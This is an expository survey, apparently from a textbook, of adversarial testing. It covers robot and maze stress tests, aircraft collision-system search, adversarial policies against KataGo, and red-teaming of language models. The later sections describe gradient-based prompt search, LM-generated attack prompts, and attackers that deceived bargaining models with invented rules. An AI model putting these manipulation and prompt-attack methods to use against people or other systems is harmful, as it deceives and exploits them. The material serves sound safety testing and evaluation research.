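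Real agents don't divide up so neatly. Suppose early versions of a robot fall because they step too late. Further training fixes this by teaching the robot a quick turn, but the turn tips it over from poses that the early versions handled well. The records would show those poses as safe, so the predictor would steer the search away from them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough when the target's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

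There are two partial remedies. The humanoid's predictor compares each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in its records, and raises its estimate of the chance of failure when even these are not very similar. A tester can also run random testing alongside the guided estimate and use the random result whenever random testing finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Neither remedy would catch the robot that tips over when it turns if the dangerous poses resemble recorded ones and come up too rarely for random testing to find.

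A simpler use of the training records is to replay them. The searcher runs the finished agent on each recorded situation in which it failed during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, this found a fall after a median of 10,000 runs, about a tenth as many as random testing needed, with almost no extra programming. But an agent can learn to cope with the situations it met in training and still have the underlying weakness. For one of the five humanoids, none of the recorded situations still caused a fall, so the search had to return to random testing. On the driving task, replay found no failures. The cars had trained on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crashes had happened on tracks that the reference distribution could produce. The finished cars drove all of those tracks safely. The predictor does better because it generalises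 from the recorded failures to situations the agent has never met.

### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

A searcher can also alter the input directly, without using old records. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, tested agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view. The agents trained on mazes generated by a program, and on average they did as well as people. The searcher changed the structure of the maze to minimise the agent's expected reward. According to Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, the search used no gradients. It used only the results of runs, which is enough when the searcher can average repeated runs on the same maze to tell a slightly worse maze from a slightly better one.

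The search produced mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never turns up such mazes. The failure probability stayed high after the researchers removed many of the walls, even though the resulting mazes were simpler than those the search had started from or found. Ordinary difficulty, such as a large number of dead ends, therefore doesn't explain the failures.

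The same mazes also defeated other agents, including some with a very different network architecture. Ruderman and colleagues asked whether the distribution of training mazes contains biases that good average performance hides, and the shared failures are better explained by such biases than by a quirk of one network's weights. If networks with different designs fail in the same mazes, two versions of one network may well do so too, which gives some indirect support to the idea of learning from weaker agents. The maze search shows that these failures exist but, unlike the humanoid experiments, doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

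More recent work suggests that navigation agents also have individual weaknesses. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looks for measurable features of a house that predict when a particular agent will fail to reach a target. The success rate of one agent, DD-PPO, varies by 28.5 points with how much of the target's room has a view of the target. For another, Uni-NaVid, the largest difference is 37.3 points, depending on how much of the shortest route the agent must cover before the target first comes into view. The number of rooms on the route makes a difference of 34.8 points for Uni-NaVid. Such a description is more useful to a developer than a single bad maze because it identifies the property to vary next. The method generates new environments from each agent's top-ranked weakness.

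### Rewarding the searcher for likely failures

In many simulators, a search for any failure at all can always find one. If it controls the other cars, it can make one swerve into the target's lane too late for any driver to avoid the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why it searches for the most likely failure and not just any failure.

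Their searcher intervenes throughout a run. At each time step t, with the simulation in state s_t, it chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre. A probability model says how likely each disturbance is. Among all sequences that end in failure, the searcher wants the one with the highest value of

P(x₀ | s₀) × P(x₁ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂) × …

Reinforcement learning adds rewards rather than multiplying them, so each step's reward is the logarithm of that step's probability. At the end of the run, the searcher receives a constant bonus R if the target failed, or a reward of −d if it did not, where d is how far the run was from a failure.

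Suppose three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, would bring an aircraft down. The logarithms of their probabilities add up to −6.9. A rare gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000, followed by two ordinary ones with a probability of 1 in 2 each, would also bring it down, but scores −8.3. The three moderate gusts score higher because they are four times as likely. The bonus has to outweigh these penalties, or the searcher would score highest by letting the aircraft fly on in calm air.

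Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. It was still under development, and the US Federal Aviation Administration gave the researchers prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see. They therefore let the searcher control only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the searcher can return to any promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. The searcher used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible seed sequences, uses most of its runs on the branches with the best rewards so far, and keeps trying less-explored branches in case they turn out better.

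In the two-aircraft tests, the seeds determined how the pilots flew when no warning was active. When the system issued a warning, the simulated pilots followed it perfectly after five seconds, or after three seconds for later warnings in the same encounter. The sensors had no noise. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data and were selected to be realistic but likely to bring the aircraft close together. The researchers searched 100 such encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and in 18 of them found a near mid-air collision (a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot limits described earlier).

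The 18% figure is not an estimate of risk, because both the starting positions and the pilots' manoeuvres were chosen to cause trouble. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether no near-collision was possible or the search missed one. Estimates of risk came from conventional simulations, such as one with about six million encounters in which the probability of a near-collision was 0.017% with ACAS X and 0.022% with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was to replace.

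The search showed how the remaining near-collisions happen. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, began to climb as instructed, and the system reversed its advice too late. In others, pilots manoeuvred against the advice before complying. The researchers passed their findings to the team developing ACAS X.

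They also built a version that compares two systems. It runs one simulator with ACAS X and one with TCAS, gives both the same seeds, and rewards the searcher when the aircraft nearly collide in the ACAS X simulator but not in the TCAS one. This deals with the swerving-car problem, because the searcher earns no reward for an encounter that no system could survive. The comparison can also show whether a new version of a system has faults that the old one did not.

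The probability densities reported for these failures do not measure risk, because a density belongs to one exact sequence of disturbances, while the risk also depends on all the slightly different sequences that would cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give the altitude crossing a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Another near-collision, in which one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply, has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about twelve times higher, yet they describe that combination as operationally very rare. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that such densities have no useful meaning, even for comparing one failure with another, and that readers may mistake them for evidence of an exceptionally safe system.

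Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, use importance sampling to estimate that wider risk. They take a failing sequence found by adaptive stress testing and centre the distribution of disturbances on it. They then run the simulator many more times and weight each failure as described above. At each step they sometimes draw from the original distribution instead, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. This gives an estimated probability of the failure mode around that sequence. They demonstrated the method on a simulated aircraft landing itself in gusty wind. They caution that the estimates tend to be too low, because the samples may concentrate in one part of the failure mode, and suggest also using ordinary random testing to put an upper limit on the total risk.

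Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to taxiing aircraft, small drones, flight management systems and cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found, and it found them more efficiently. A neural network can also learn to cause failures from many starting states, whereas the results of a tree search apply only to the state it started from.

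### Driving and robotics in 2026

Newer methods are designed to extract more from each failure than a score. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that many different behaviours can produce the same reward. A car that brakes too late and one that misjudges a gap may both receive the reward for a crash, although a developer would want to test them differently. *SPHINX* therefore bases new traffic scenarios on evidence of why a particular driving policy failed, so that they test the same mechanism again. This makes good use of computationally demanding simulations, but relying on explanations of known failures could narrow the search. Lipkis and Agogino raise a similar concern about hand-guided searches, in which a tester who looks where failures are expected may never find an unexpected one.

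*ROBOGATE* (2026) tests robot policies by concentrating samples on the zone between success and failure, where a small change in conditions such as friction or an object's mass decides the outcome. It criticises worst-case search because a tester learns about the worst point but little about the conditions under which the robot becomes unreliable. A map of the boundary is more useful for deciding where a robot may safely work. But the map can cover only the conditions the tester thought to vary, and it becomes harder to draw as more are added.

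Gross and colleagues find no mature software that supports all the main kinds of policy testing, partly because simulators differ even in basics such as how they report the end of a run. Their own tool can pass a simulator's source code to a language model, GPT-4, which chooses which quantities to vary and writes the test cases. For a standard exercise in which a policy balances a pole on a cart, GPT-4 chose gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole.

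## How can a weak opponent beat a much stronger agent?

An opponent that doesn't play well in general can still beat a stronger agent if it has learned that agent's particular mistakes. Suppose a fixed policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round. No other strategy does better against this policy, although anyone who noticed the pattern could beat the paper player every round by playing scissors.

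Game theorists call such a reply a best response, and its gain measures how exploitable the policy is. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a policy's exploitability as

(the most any opponent can win against it) − (what that opponent would win at equilibrium).

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, and each wins nothing on average, so the example policy's exploitability is a quarter of a point. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In large games nobody can compute the best response exactly, but any opponent that beats a policy shows that its exploitability is at least the opponent's average winnings. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make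 one fixed agent fail.

### Turning two players into one

Game-playing agents usually learn by self-play, against current or earlier copies of themselves. An agent searching for a policy's failures instead plays against a frozen copy of that policy, so it faces a one-player problem.

Gleave and colleagues express the idea as follows. In state s, the searcher takes action a and the target takes action b. The function T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of the next state, and R(s, a, b, s′) is the searcher's reward if that state is s′. Once the target's policy π is fixed, b is only a random draw that depends on s, so it can become part of the environment:

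T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b) and R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′), with b drawn from π(· | s).

The searcher's own action is now the only choice left. This is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, and the searcher wants the policy with the highest expected value of

R′₀ + γR′₁ + γ²R′₂ + …

Here R′ₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Even a searcher that knows the rules perfectly doesn't know T′, because T′ depends on how the target will move, so it has to learn by playing. But it needs to find only one reliable way to win, which is easier than the target's job of coping with every possible opponent.

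### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues trained a searcher against simulated robots that play simple contact sports. Other researchers had already trained these target robots in pairs, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The searcher trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

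In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial policy won 86% while lying on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversarial policy also never stood up in a penalty shoot-out. In sumo wrestling, where a wrestler who falls loses at once, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but it beat two other targets only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best ordinary wrestlers did.

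The runner's network receives the joint positions of both the runner and the blocker. To test whether the blocker was winning by influencing what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, typical starting position.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker wins | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker wins | 86% | 1% or less |

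Blinding the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker, but the blinded runner won 99% of the time against the adversarial blocker. So the runner was physically able to win, and seeing the adversarial blocker made it fall.

A body lying on the ground is also an unfamiliar sight, but that alone does not seem to explain the falls. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. Each won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They did well only in the penalty shoot-out, winning 30% to 50% of the time.

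The activations inside the target's network are also evidence that unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't defeat the target. The researchers recorded these activations during play against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Activations during play against the adversarial policy were the least likely under this model, but those during play against a random opponent were only slightly more likely, and the random opponent still loses nearly every time. The adversarial policy wins because its training selected unfamiliar behaviour that makes the target fall.

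Gleave and colleagues expected a target to be more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of its input. In sumo between humanoids, 24 of the target's inputs describe the opponent's joint positions, compared with 15 in sumo between four-legged robots called ants. The adversarial policies did much worse against the ants. This fits the hypothesis, but it compares only two bodies, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple.

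They also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversarial blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker could no longer play well against the ordinary one. A runner trained against both kept more of its skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then repeated the search on each retrained runner and found new adversarial policies that won at least as often as the original had. These lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. Retraining may therefore have stopped the runner from falling at the sight of its opponent but left it vulnerable to being tripped.

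### A search against a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially good at their sports, so a far stronger agent might have been harder to beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program usually combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search over possible continuations. Each pass through the tree is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

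The searcher's program also used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's moves in the tree by querying KataGo's network, which requires grey-box access. Ordinary self-play programs predict the opponent's replies with their own network, because the opponent is a copy of themselves. The searcher usually ignored KataGo's own tree search, because simulating it at every step would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

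The searcher's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo. It therefore first played old, weaker versions from KataGo's published training history and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. It could learn even from lost games because its network also trained on side tasks, such as predicting which player would end up owning each point on the board.

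The adversarial policy's first successful strategy relied on how a game of Go ends. The game stops when both players pass, and the player with more territory wins. Human players agree on which stones cannot avoid capture and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which computer programs use, all stones stay on the board, and a stray enemy stone can stop a whole area from counting as territory. The adversarial policy secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed as if it had won, and the adversarial policy passed too and won on the count. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

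In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a commenter objected that the attack exploits a technicality and that KataGo would have won under human rules, but later said this was less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them. After its last move in these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. KataGo had therefore misjudged the game it was trained to play, though a little search was usually enough to avoid the error. With 16 visits per move, it almost always avoided the trap.

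Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversarial policy lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the search against the modified KataGo and found a different attack that did not rely on a technicality.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A large group with few liberties is in danger, and a competent player will add liberties, connect it to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it.

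The cyclic attack begins with a small group of the attacker's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could easily save the ring for most of this time, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find the right move. But KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% and plays elsewhere. Its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

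The table gives the attack's win rates. The adversarial policy itself used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing | Attack's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Forbidden | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Allowed | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Allowed | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Allowed | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the last figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. More search helps, but it is hardly a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, a Go expert on the team identified its last chance to win. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these positions. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move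 even with a billion. Tree search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges the ring, the search has to reach the capture to discover the mistake. The adversarial policy had also trained against KataGo with as many as 131,072 visits, and during that training it learned to set traps that took longer to close.

These win rates probably understate KataGo's weakness. The adversarial policy lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. The expert studied those losses and found that in five of them the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. It could have found the right move each time by simulating some of KataGo's search.

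The adversarial policy plays Go poorly. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. A novice on the team also beat it. The researchers wanted a policy that beats KataGo but loses to an amateur whom KataGo beats, because otherwise they might simply have trained a better Go player. Training the policy took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

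### From one program to others, and to a person

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversarial policy against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The best human players almost never beat these programs, so even a few wins are notable. The policy was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

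A person was much better at transferring the attack to other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the recorded games and learned the method well enough to use it without a computer's help. He placed a small group as bait, encircled the ring that formed around it, and secured enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which the researchers had not built and which was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero too, each with 100,000 visits per move.

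Other people have since used cyclic attacks successfully, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable programs. The unmodified adversarial policy's low win rates therefore reflect the limits of that policy more than the extent of the weakness. Pelrine had learned the principle behind the attack, so he could adapt it when a program responded differently.

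### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may learn something like walking along its stones in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the walk keeps circling and counts the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties and the stones attacking it have six, the ring will lose the race, but a network that goes round twice counts eight and rates the ring as safe. Wu estimates that the faulty method works in more than 99.9% of natural games. Even when it miscounts, the group is often safe anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn something more complicated.

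Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of this account by breaking the ring in positions that contained one. They moved or recoloured one or two stones, without changing which groups were safe or what the best moves were. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of its network responded very differently to the two versions. Those channels hardly reacted when the researchers made a similar break in a group that did not form a ring.

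If KataGo misjudges rings because they are rare in its training games, adding more of them should help. Its developers added rings to 0.08% of its training games, and the original attack stopped working, although further training let the adversarial policy win again. Other programs trained by self-play should share the fault, and Wu had found that ELF and Leela Zero misjudged rings a couple of years before anyone built an attack around them. Wang and colleagues' search found how to cause this known misjudgement in almost every game.

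All the vulnerable programs also used convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. This could plausibly lead a program to trace the ring one step at a time. To test this, researchers at FAR AI trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits per move, it was just short of superhuman, but it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, so the way these programs learn is a more likely cause.

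### What self-play leaves out

An agent that learns from its own games corrects its mistakes only in the situations that come up in those games. The robots' usual opponents ran, kicked and wrestled, and the copies of itself that KataGo played rarely built big vulnerable rings. In other situations the policy may still act sensibly, as the robots did against random opponents, but training hasn't corrected its errors there, and an opponent trained against the frozen policy can find them.

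If narrow experience is the cause, training against a wider range of opponents should make an agent harder to surprise, though perhaps weaker against agents like itself. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports this pattern in a card game with hidden cards. In one of its training recipes, A-plus, the agent played 58% to 60% of its late training games against fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of itself, about twice the share in another recipe. A-plus agents came near the bottom in a play-off among the paper's own agents, but they did best against all four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. They also did better against every outside opponent than agents from a recipe that differed in a single setting, although the researchers had no record of how often those agents had met fixed opponents in training.

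Another explanation is that the game may not be transitive. In a transitive game, players can be ranked so that each beats everyone below. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and an agent that always learns to beat its latest self could move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. Idealised forms of self-play do converge to an equilibrium, but practical ones may not. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that games such as Go become more transitive as players get better, in which case only a still stronger player should beat KataGo. But a novice-level policy beats KataGo nearly every time, which is strong evidence against relying on this argument.

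The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If self-play fails because it keeps cycling through the same strategies, algorithms designed to find equilibria should produce policies that are harder to exploit. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested several families of such algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five games. Exploitability can be computed exactly in these games, so the results did not depend on the strength of any attacker. The specialised algorithms did no better than generic reinforcement learning with self-play, which gives little reason to single out simple self-play as the cause. The result may not carry over to Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute exploitability exactly.

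Self-play does make agents less exploitable, though it doesn't remove every weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against several frozen policies for a two-player game, and a policy that had learned without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all those that had learned with one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained best-response agents against successive versions of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers earned less as Solly's self-play went on, ending at about 0.25 units per round. That figure is only a lower limit on Solly's exploitability, because low earnings can result from an attacker's inadequate search as well as from a robust policy.

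### Opponents in card games, bargaining and teams

Games are not always transitive, so an agent's results against ordinary opponents may not be a good guide to how it fares under attack. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compares the two in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. ByteRL, the reigning champion, chooses its moves without search. Rubin repeated an earlier attack by other researchers, training an opponent against a frozen copy of ByteRL. The opponent was winning 90% of games within 50 rounds of training, and its win rate settled at 90.1%, with a peak of 97.0%.

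Rubin's own agent guesses what cards the opponent may hold, plans a whole turn, and picks the plan with the best average result over many guesses. The same attack won only 61.9% of games against it when the agent made 16 guesses per decision, and 69.3% when the agent made 64. One might expect this agent to be easier to exploit, because its search evaluates each guess as if both hands were visible, which game theorists call unsound.

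Rubin concludes that agents which are evenly matched in ordinary play can differ by 28 points under attack. The comparison is a little loose, because the version that played ByteRL about level made 64 guesses and knew nothing about its opponent's deck, while the version with the 28-point advantage made 16 guesses and knew which cards were in the deck. Still, no version of the agent was nearly as exploitable as ByteRL. Like the KataGo results, Rubin's indicate that search helps, but they also suggest that more search of the same kind may not help further.

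The opponent can also be a language model trying to make money. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), an attacker bargained with six fixed language models. A search repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most, with no other criterion for a successful attack. In one game, two players divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30 if they make a deal. A deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, and refusing leaves both players with nothing. If the attacker makes more than 40, the target has accepted a loss it could have avoided by refusing.

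Before the search, the attacker made about 20 to 22 units per game from each model. The table shows its average profit after the search, over 20 games with each model.

| Target | Attacker's profit | Target's profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

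GPT-5.2 lost far more than Kimi-K2, even though it looks the hardest to exploit when measured by the attacker's profit. Every deal creates 40 units in total, so average results for the attacker and GPT-5.2 that add up to 26 imply that only 13 of the 20 games (65%) ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 refused a deal in the other seven and lost about 20 units on each deal it accepted. The other five models made a deal in every game.

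The attackers invented deadlines, technical limits and rules, and rarely needed anything like a conventional jailbreak. One told its target that a player's profit was the total minus that player's share, so a smaller share was better. This claim is easy to refute from the rules of the game, much as KataGo's ring was easy to save.

An adversarial policy can control a neutral third party instead of a direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this with an agent that shares the targets' environment. The paper criticises earlier work in which the attacker controlled one member of a cooperating team, because the team might have failed just from losing a useful member. In its experiments, making one team member act at random raised the failure rate sharply. When an attacker controls a teammate, the team's failure is therefore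 evidence of a learned exploit only if the attacker does clearly more damage than a random teammate would.

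## How is the search carried out against language models?

Most searches against language models are for prompts that cause behaviour the developer does not want, such as an insult, an invented fact or a reply in the wrong language. Choosing text is harder than choosing a robot's starting pose, partly because text is discrete. A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The attack on Atari players shifted every pixel by a tiny amount, but a token can only be replaced with a different token, such as "cat" with "car".

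The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length. The small models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token prompts, almost all of them nonsense.

Failures in text also depend on meaning. A simulator can check the height of a robot's head, but two replies with hardly a word in common can make the same false claim, and adding a few words such as "it is a myth that" can make a false reply true. The judge is therefore usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Its verdict is often only yes or no, rather than a graded score like the one for two aircraft. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosteriorBench* that most unwanted behaviours are yes-or-no matters, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does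 not.

### Language models that write the questions

A language model trained on ordinary text gives most of its probability to things a person might write, so sampling prompts from it avoids most of the nonsense. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this idea to test a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They also used Gopher, with different instructions, to generate the test prompts, and they trained a smaller network to recognise offensive replies from the chatbot.

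In the simplest version, the searcher received the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continued the list. It wrote all of the test questions, half a million different ones, and the judge marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of learning from these results. One adds five of the earlier questions to the list as examples. It picks each with a probability proportional to e^(10h), where h is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with h = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with h = 0.1. Another trains the searcher further on the questions that had caused failures. Both of these methods raised the failure rate, though the further training made the questions less varied.

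The third way is reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − h). To keep the searcher from settling on one successful question, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model it had started as. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions a and b is

KL(a ‖ b) = the average of log a(x) − log b(x), with x drawn from a.

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when a often produces text that b finds very unlikely.

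With the weakest penalty, the searcher got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so most of the increase over 3.7% came from one pattern. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as a set that paid human testers had written. Later methods reward variety directly.

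The judge rated 36% of the human testers' questions as offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simple list. The automated questions are therefore better at showing how the chatbot treats polite users. Changing the heading also let the researchers redirect the search to other failures within minutes. They found, for example, that the chatbot sometimes gave out a real hospital's telephone number as its own.

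Perez and colleagues caution that an unsuccessful search would be evidence of low risk only on the distribution of questions tested, and that a searcher trained on biased data will neglect some topics.

### Using gradients to replace tokens

A searcher with white-box access can use gradients even though tokens are discrete. Wu and Hilton describe one such method, in which the searcher changes one token at a time.

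The first step is to write each token as a long list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. The failure score s(x) is then a function of ordinary numbers, so it has a gradient. Let g(i, b) be the entry of the gradient for token b at position i. If the token now at position i is a, then replacing it with b changes the score by approximately

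g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. A 20-token prompt has nearly a million such replacements, and testing each one directly would require a separate run of the model.

Wu and Hilton's search picks a random position in the prompt, computes the gradient there, and draws a replacement token, favouring those with high estimated scores. It then has to run the model on the new prompt, because the estimate may be wrong when a whole token changes, as gradients only describe the effect of small changes. The estimate may also be wrong because tokens interact. In an example from the paper, the score might be high only when the last two tokens are the same, so the best choice for either depends on the other.

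After the run, the searcher decides whether to keep the change. Wu and Hilton want it to visit prompts in proportion to

w(x) = P(x) · e^(s(x)/T),

where P(x) is the reference distribution and T is a temperature. A low T concentrates the search on high scores, while a high T keeps it closer to ordinary inputs. If φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing prompt x′ from prompt x, the searcher accepts the proposal with probability

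min( 1, [w(x′) φ(x | x′)] / [w(x) φ(x′ | x)] ).

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. The searcher sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it leave a region where no single replacement improves the score. Wu and Hilton use the samples to estimate the probability of rare outputs, as a later section describes.

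The proposal step is adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 algorithm that searches for a high-scoring prompt rather than a representative sample. Because nothing like P(x) constrains it, such a search often produces gibberish. Gibberish can reveal a real weakness, but developers can easily filter it out, and it provides little evidence about how the model responds to the sentences that ordinary users type.

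### Investigators that work backwards from the output

A token-by-token search has to start over for each new behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) instead trains a language model, the investigator, to take a desired output and write prompts that would produce it. Training takes a lot of compute, but the investigator can then handle a new output without another search.

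In the simplest case, the output is an exact string y. If y is "over the lazy dog", the prompt "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" should work, and so should "The quick brown fox jumps". A searcher that only maximises p(y | x), the target's probability of writing y after prompt x, will return just the one that works slightly better.

Li and colleagues therefore add two terms. Let r(x | y) be the investigator's probability of writing prompt x for output y, and p(x) the target's own probability of the text x. The investigator maximises the average, over the prompts it writes, of

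log p(y | x) − β₁ log r(x | y) + β₂ log p(x).

The first term rewards success. The second rewards variety, because it is larger for prompts the investigator rarely writes. The third rewards natural text, and β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and naturalness count.

When both weights are 1, the formula has a simple meaning. By the rules of probability, p(y | x) p(x) = p(y) p(x | y), so the expression equals

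log p(y) + log p(x | y) − log r(x | y),

and its average is log p(y) − KL( r(x | y) ‖ p(x | y) ). The investigator cannot change log p(y), and a KL divergence is never negative. It therefore does best by making r(x | y) equal to p(x | y), the posterior distribution over prompts. This is the distribution of what came before y, given that y appeared, in text that the target writes by itself.

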